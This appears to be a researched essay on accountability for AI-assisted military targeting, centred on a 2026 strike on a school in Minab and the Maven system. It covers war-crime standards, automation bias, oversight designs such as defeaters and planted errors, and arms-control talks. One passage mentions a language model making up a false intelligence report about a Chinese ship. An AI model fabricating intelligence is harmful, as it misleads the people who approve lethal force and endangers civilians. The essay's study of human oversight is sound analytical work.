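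The usual remedy is compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the people killed on Iran Air 655, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The American inquiry had cleared the ship's crew, and the United States admitted no legal liability. But an international court usually can't hear a claim against a state without that state's consent, so families may get nothing if the state refuses and its own courts won't hear them.

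### Was the Minab strike a war crime?

American forces aimed at a school that an outdated record listed as a naval facility. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, attacking a building that was in fact civilian breaches the rule of distinction on its face. The United States accepts a good-faith belief that the target was lawful, but only if the belief was reasonable. Failing to verify the use of a fixed building when public satellite images showed it would separately breach the duty of precaution. The article also reports that three missiles struck one after another, which raises a further question about precautions if nobody reassessed the target after the first.

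Just Security nevertheless considers a conviction under the Rome Statute unlikely, because nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a school. Bo, by contrast, thinks the failure to verify was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

Her conclusion moves too quickly from what a recent picture would have shown to what the planners were aware of. A person who saw only the old record would not have seen the painted walls. But experienced planners knew that old records are often wrong, and the question is whether that general knowledge is enough for recklessness. CNN later reported that commanders approved some strikes despite warnings about outdated records, which strengthens Bo's case, especially if one of those warnings concerned the school.

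The same report would matter for command responsibility. Just Security doubts that Article 28 could apply unless commanders had been specifically warned. But it uses the Statute's test for civilian superiors, which is whether they consciously disregarded clear information. Military commanders are held to the lower "should have known" standard. The more serious obstacle to applying Article 28 is that the commanders' subordinates may not have committed a crime.

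In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is well below the proof a criminal court needs, and the mission had received no answers from the American government. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission judged the failure to update and verify the intelligence to be more than negligence, and held that the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

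The mission based this on more than the database. It found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times. That differs from the account officials gave reporters, though planners may have had both the old record and a newer tip. The mission also cited what it called the American government's "deprioritisation" of preventing civilian harm, shown in leaders' public statements, according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*. Such statements are weak evidence of what the people who approved this target knew.

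The label "indiscriminate" is also awkward. An indiscriminate attack is normally one not aimed at a specific military target, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The label fits only if aiming precisely at a building without checking what it is counts as failing to aim at a military target. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime, so the finding also depends on customary law, where the required state of mind is less settled.

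Some lawyers who accept much of the report found this part weak. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticises the mission's analysis but accepts that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

The US State Department said it gives the findings no credibility, and a White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council, which created the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense". President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. If he is right, that would be a defence against a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not against one of recklessness or of failing to take precautions.

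If staff trusted Maven to flag old data, intent would be harder to prove, but the duty to verify would remain. Bo argues that such platforms let planners choose their data and flag its age, so using outdated data would itself be a failure of precaution. It is unclear whether Maven had these features before the strike, since Palantir reportedly added functions for rechecking old intelligence afterwards.

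The ICC is unlikely to settle any of this. Heidi Matthews, a Canadian law professor, told the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times that the court is not an option because neither country has joined the Rome Statute (*AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*). Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but would not have to show that the person meant to hit a school. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to correct the record. The military's inquiry can lead to disciplinary sanctions, according to Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026).

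### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, in an attack that nobody blamed on AI, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran the hospital and had given its coordinates to the military.

The crew were looking for a nearby government building that the Taliban had seized. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said the aircraft's targeting system had first pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew still went by the description. A minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that the coordinates were on the no-strike list. As on the Vincennes, the crew might have avoided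 the error by trusting their instruments more.

US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that term was "typically reserved for intentional acts". The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as removal from command and letters of reprimand, but none of them faced criminal charges.

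The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller objects to the idea that autonomous weapons create a special accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) describes his objection as a comparison with human mistakes. Kunduz supports it, because a crew who honestly mistake a hospital for a Taliban position lack criminal intent just as much as a crew misled by software. If nobody goes to prison for Minab, AI may therefore have little to do with it. But software could still make the problem larger by causing more honest mistakes, and investigators may find its workings harder to reconstruct than a radio conversation.

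### Whether the law rewards not looking

Suppose two officers each review 100 files, ten of which wrongly identify a civilian as an enemy. The first reads every file, rejects eight of the ten, and approves the other two despite some doubt. The second approves all ten without opening any files or suspecting an error.

Under the ICC's standard, neither officer is likely to be guilty. If recklessness were enough, a prosecutor could charge the first officer over two deaths, because she saw a risk, but not the second, who saw none. Only the first officer could then be prosecuted, even though she prevented eight wrongful attacks and the second prevented none. Under a negligence offence, the second officer could be liable for all ten, and the first only for approvals that were unreasonable.

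A law that excuses honest mistakes gives people some reason not to check. The effect is probably modest, because most officers don't want to kill civilians and few expect anyone to prosecute them. An officer who protects herself by not opening files also takes a risk. If she suspected what was in them, a court may doubt that her mistake was honest, and software records could show that she habitually approved targets without looking.

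Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even *strict liability*, which requires no fault, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He cites the flight-simulator research in which participants who were held accountable made fewer errors, but notes that other researchers dispute that effect. Strict liability for reviewers would be hard to justify because it would punish an officer even if she had checked everything she could, and it could make her a moral crumple zone. Negligence avoids this problem because what is reasonable depends on the time and information she had.

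For now, the main limit on the incentive is military discipline, which allows commanders to punish carelessness without proof of intent. The American military used it after Kunduz, but it deters less when the commanders who demanded speed also decide whether to punish anyone for failing to check.

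## Changes meant to prevent such errors

After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command began to use more AI to check its intelligence. It also worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven team to make dozens of adjustments to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also added more public data about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

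These changes address the outdated record and the reviewers' lack of outside information, two causes of the error at Minab. Before the war, the Pentagon's AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets, according to Albergotti, and reviewers had to notice something odd about a fixed site before anyone ran an automated comparison of images. If Maven now checks fixed sites even when no one is suspicious, it could catch mistakes like the one at Minab. The software can do this quickly, but people still have to investigate whatever it flags.

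The Los Angeles Times reports that a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody has said how many errors the software missed, so this doesn't show what share it catches.

Maven also cannot correct the Pentagon's official database. If an analyst uses Maven to discover that a "naval facility" is a school, the next planner will find the same wrong entry unless someone corrects the database. The 2019 remark about the Minab site had no effect because nobody made that correction. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a newer database, MARS, but the move to it is behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

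### When a second automated check helps

An automated check can catch errors that people miss, but people may also check less carefully because they have it. Suppose a list contains 100 wrong targets, and reviewers catch half of them without an automated check. The army then adds software that flags some of the wrong targets, and reviewers reject all of those.

| Share of wrong targets the software flags | Share of the rest that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
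|---|---|---|
| No software | 50% | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | None | 50 |
| 30% | None | 70 |

If reviewers keep checking as before, the software halves the number of errors. If they check only flagged targets, it doesn't reduce errors at all, and weaker software increases them. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the strike. Now that it flags some, they have more reason to stop checking for themselves.

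The flight-simulator research suggests how good such a checker has to be. French and Lindsay report that in the 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without the aid noticed 97 percent of the same problems. If people with the aid notice every problem it announces, it has to announce about 93 percent of all problems for them to miss no more than they would without it (0.41 × 0.07 ≈ 0.03). These figures come from students in a simulator, so they are only a rough guide to Maven.

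To be independent, the second check mainly needs a different source of information. A program that rereads the same database entry will find the same naval facility. A recent satellite image or a public map could contradict the entry, so the new public data may be the most useful of Central Command's changes. However, an enemy could falsify public data, for example by listing a headquarters as a clinic.

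An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, proposes using AI as a "live red team" that would continually challenge the legal, ethical and strategic case for each recommended target. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The red team would also be of limited use if it had only the original file to work from.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

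The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American government paper explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons and types of warfare. The directive calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

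It also requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again if the way it operates changes. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, and their training must cover the weapon's limitations. If a weapon needs special review, senior officials must approve it before development starts and again before anyone uses it, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this if the need is urgent.

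The directive's requirements don't apply to Maven, because the directive covers only weapons. If the training requirement had applied, someone would have had to teach Central Command's staff whether Maven checked the age of its intelligence. That would have addressed their false expectation with almost no delay. The testing requirement would cause more delay. Central Command and its partners made dozens of changes to Maven within seven months of the Minab strike, and fully retesting it each time could have delayed improvements meant to prevent a similar error.

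In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to reflect AI's progress, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The updated directive had apparently not appeared by late July, when Just Security was still arguing that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update. By law the Pentagon must tell congressional committees about any change within 30 days.

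Trump's memorandum also directs the military to adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, has a similar tension. NDTV reports that the doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm but also says that AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations" and that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. In June the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks on their own, to support targeting and other decisions. It promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, but that promise doesn't specify how much time officers will have to exercise their judgment.

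Limits on autonomous weapons in a supplier's contract can also fail to cover decision support. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, and Anthropic sued after the administration tried to cut it off from government work. War on the Rocks reports that Maven was running Claude during the Iran war, when it helped to generate and prioritise targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented that use, because people approved the strikes.

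Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The Geneva talks and human control

Many people who want a treaty on autonomous weapons ask for *meaningful human control*, a disputed standard for how well a person must understand a use of force and how much time and power they must have to intervene. The November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons did not adopt a rule on this. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and will also recommend whether it should be binding.

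Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Anews reports that the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the United Nations a month earlier. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

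Even the treaty the Red Cross wants would probably not cover systems like Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the targets. If it banned drones from attacking people on their own, it might also encourage armies to add approvers who have no time to judge, such as a lieutenant with four seconds to press a button. A rule requiring approvers to have a recent image and enough time to study it would be harder to get round. But other countries would struggle to verify that an army was following the rule, because they would have to see how its officers worked as well as what weapons it owned.

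### Software that raises doubts

Jovchevski and colleagues report that having software explain its recommendations does not reliably stop people from accepting wrong ones, and sometimes makes people more likely to accept them. They prefer tools that give people a reason to hesitate.

One such tool, a *Reflection Machine*, asks users questions about a recommendation before they act on it. In medicine, where researchers have explored the idea, it might ask a doctor whether another diagnosis would fit or point out something unusual about the patient. It might ask the captain what she has seen that shows the driver of the white van is a courier and not a delivery man. To answer, she would probably have to open the photograph, so the question directly counters weak automation bias. It may also help with the strong form, because she would have to give her own reasons before deferring. At Minab,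 a useful question would have been when someone had last photographed the building.

People may start to trust the Reflection Machine too much instead. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it asks questions and does not supply facts, so there is less for anyone to believe wrongly. That is a good reply, but questions can mislead by what they leave out. If the machine asks only about the driver's phone calls, the captain may assume that he doesn't need to think any more about the van. Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that developers have become better at keeping language models from making things up. The false report about the Chinese ship makes that less reassuring, although a system that only asks questions should do less damage than one that writes intelligence reports.

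Officers may also learn which answers make the questions stop. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that any compulsory routine can become a formality, and suggest asking unpredictable follow-up questions about what the user has written. They also warn that over months of use, a person and a language model may adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging.

If a Reflection Machine questioned reviewers for two minutes about each of 1,000 targets, the questions would take about 33 hours, or about three hours if 12 reviewers split the work. A Patriot crew with 60 seconds to react could not use one. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend the machines only where people have some time to think, and they point to military designs that assign moral decisions to a stage when the responsible person has that time. For a Patriot battery, this could mean questioning the rules for automatic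 firing a day in advance. The researchers cite work suggesting that such tools can make people more critical, but a targeting cell in wartime would be a much harder test.

*Defeaters* are signals in the software that give the user a reason to doubt its advice. In 2025, Veluwenkamp and Buijsman proposed designing systems around defeaters and distinguished two types. An *undercutting* defeater casts doubt on the data or how the system processed them, for example by warning that a record is ten years old. A *rebutting* defeater presents evidence for a different answer, such as a business listing for a school at the same address. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters work better against automation bias because they show the user the contrary evidence.

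CNN's report that commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old records gives this view some support. Such a warning is easy to dismiss when many records are old, but a photograph of children on a football pitch would have been much harder to ignore. For the captain, a defeater could be as simple as moving the photograph of the bread delivery from the bottom of the file to the top, next to the score, which would take her a few seconds.

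Too many defeaters (objections to a conclusion) can overload people, who may then ignore them all. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software raises an objection to 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. Reviewers then see 16 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones, or about six unjustified objections for each justified one. Spending 15 minutes on each objection would take 28.5 hours, compared with 250 hours to spend that long on every target. But reviewers may spend less time on each objection after dismissing several in a row.

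### Options in place of verdicts

French and Lindsay want military AI never to offer only one option, because they think a single option becomes "the voice of authority". The software would set out several courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. When time is short, it might just report what it detects or remind troops of their rules of engagement.

French and Lindsay give the example of Haditha in Iraq, where American Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. According to research they cite, the Marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of explosives. Software could have reported that the car was not carrying a heavy load and left the decision to the Marines. French and Lindsay also draw on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which hearing someone dissent could make participants less obedient to an authority. They hope that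 software could provide such dissent.

Their proposal fits the finding that people defer more when software recommends a specific action than when it only supports their analysis. But they don't report testing it, and all the options on a list can depend on the same false belief. The captain's system could suggest striking the van now, striking it outside the town, or following it, and all three options would be based on the assumption that the driver is a courier. To prevent her error, the software would also have to suggest who else he might be. War on the Rocks describes a related "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

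When software lists three options instead of one, an officer needs more time to read them, and under pressure may simply take the first, which is then still in effect a recommendation. An army could find out how often this happens by shuffling the order of the options and checking whether officers still choose whichever is at the top.

### Knowledge, authority and shared responsibility

Pfaff calls for oversight of people's dependence on AI, partly out of concern for whether they can fairly be held responsible for what they approve. An officer can fairly be held responsible only if she knows how her system fails and has the authority to refuse its advice.

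General lessons about AI are unlikely to be enough. An officer using Maven needs to know which records it checks, how old they may be, and what it has recently got wrong. She also needs to still be able to do the work herself. French and Lindsay describe how the US Naval Academy stopped requiring courses in navigating by the stars, then brought them back after hearing from the fleet that the skill was a useful backup and helped sailors notice when satellite navigation was wrong. A targeting team could similarly work through a few targets each month without the software. It would process fewer targets on those days, but would keep in practice and find out how its judgments compared with the system's.

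An officer's authority to refuse means little if refusing takes much more work than approving, for example when only refusals need a long justification. An army could require a one-sentence explanation for either decision. At half a minute each, 1,000 explanations would take reviewers a little over eight hours in total.

Sharing responsibility means that the people who set the pace also answer for it. Before a campaign, a commander could sign for the system's threshold, its expected error rate and the time that reviewers will have. Signing in advance adds nothing to the time each target takes, and makes it harder to put all the blame on the last person to approve a strike. Participants in the flight-simulator experiments answered for their accuracy or overall performance, so an army that judges its officers by how many targets they process should not expect the benefit seen there.

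### Time and independent staff

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, but reviewers may have much more or less time. If ten teams work in parallel, each has over 14 minutes per target, and reviewers can check planned targets days before an attack. To find out how long reviewers had, an investigator would need to know how many people worked on the target list and for how many hours.

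A minimum review time per target limits how fast commanders can demand approvals. If 20 reviewers each work 40 hours before an attack, a minimum of one hour per target would limit the list to 800 targets, and a minimum of two hours would limit it to 400. The benefit is harder to predict than the slowdown. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people without a time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with one. Extra time may therefore prevent few errors unless reviewers can use it to check the target, for example by finding a recent picture.

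Staff who specialise in civilian harm can help use that time well. Newswav's *Trump officials scrapped Pentagon blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing such harm added more thorough planning, maps of where civilians live and work, and investigations after attacks. These specialists can notice an unmarked school beside a genuine target, which a reviewer who checks only the target may miss.

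The Los Angeles Times reports that they also develop less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Unlike checks that only look for wrong targets, this might protect civilians even when the target is correct. For example, if the army has correctly identified a militant who lives with his family, a proposal to attack him somewhere else might save the family.

Central Command's team had only one member left by the time of the error at Minab. To catch an error like that, the team would need more people, its own sources and a place in the planning. It would also help if its members reported to someone whose success did not depend on the number of strikes. They could work while the lawyers reviewed the same targets, so their checks need not delay a strike by the full time they take.

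### Planted errors

An army could measure how often its reviewers catch false recommendations by mixing some in with the real ones. Airports similarly use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. Suppose an army adds 50 false targets to 1,000 real recommendations, which increases the reviewers' work by 5 percent, and they reject 40 of the false ones. Their measured catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent.

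Planted errors would also give reviewers practice and feedback that they rarely get in war. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong man may never find out, but her supervisor can tell her the same day if she approves a planted target. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often when they received feedback and rewards.

The test would have to include errors like the one at Minab, where the file looks consistent and only outside information shows the mistake. If every planted target were an obvious mistake, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof, the measured catch rate would be much too high. The army would also have to plant some targets it had already confirmed as genuine, to find out whether reviewers were scoring well by rejecting everything.

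The main danger is that someone attacks a planted target. An automatic block would have to stop each planted target before its coordinates reached a weapon, and the army would have to test that block before planting any targets. Exercises avoid the danger, but reviewers who know that nothing is at stake may behave differently.

### Records and pauses

An article in War on the Rocks argues that targeting systems must leave a record that investigators can follow. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software selected a target, an army can learn much less from its mistakes.

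A useful log would record what was on the reviewer's screen, which warnings she dismissed, how long she had, and which version and threshold the software was using. At Minab, such a log could show whether the people who approved the school as a target saw a warning about old data, or saw no warning and took its absence as reassurance. Keeping the log would take reviewers no extra time. But it would not prove that they paid attention, since an officer can leave a photograph open while she does something else. It would also be of little use to the public if the commanders it embarrassed could keep it secret.

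An army can also stop and look for the cause before the same mistake happens again. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Under such a rule, the Army might have restricted automatic firing after the first Patriot shootdown in 2003, and Lieutenant White might have survived.

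Pausing Maven altogether would severely disrupt a campaign like the one in Iran, where the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes. A narrower rule could suspend only attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody had recently checked, and let troops keep defending themselves against missiles and aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. They could have begun such a pause that day, before most of the strikes took place.
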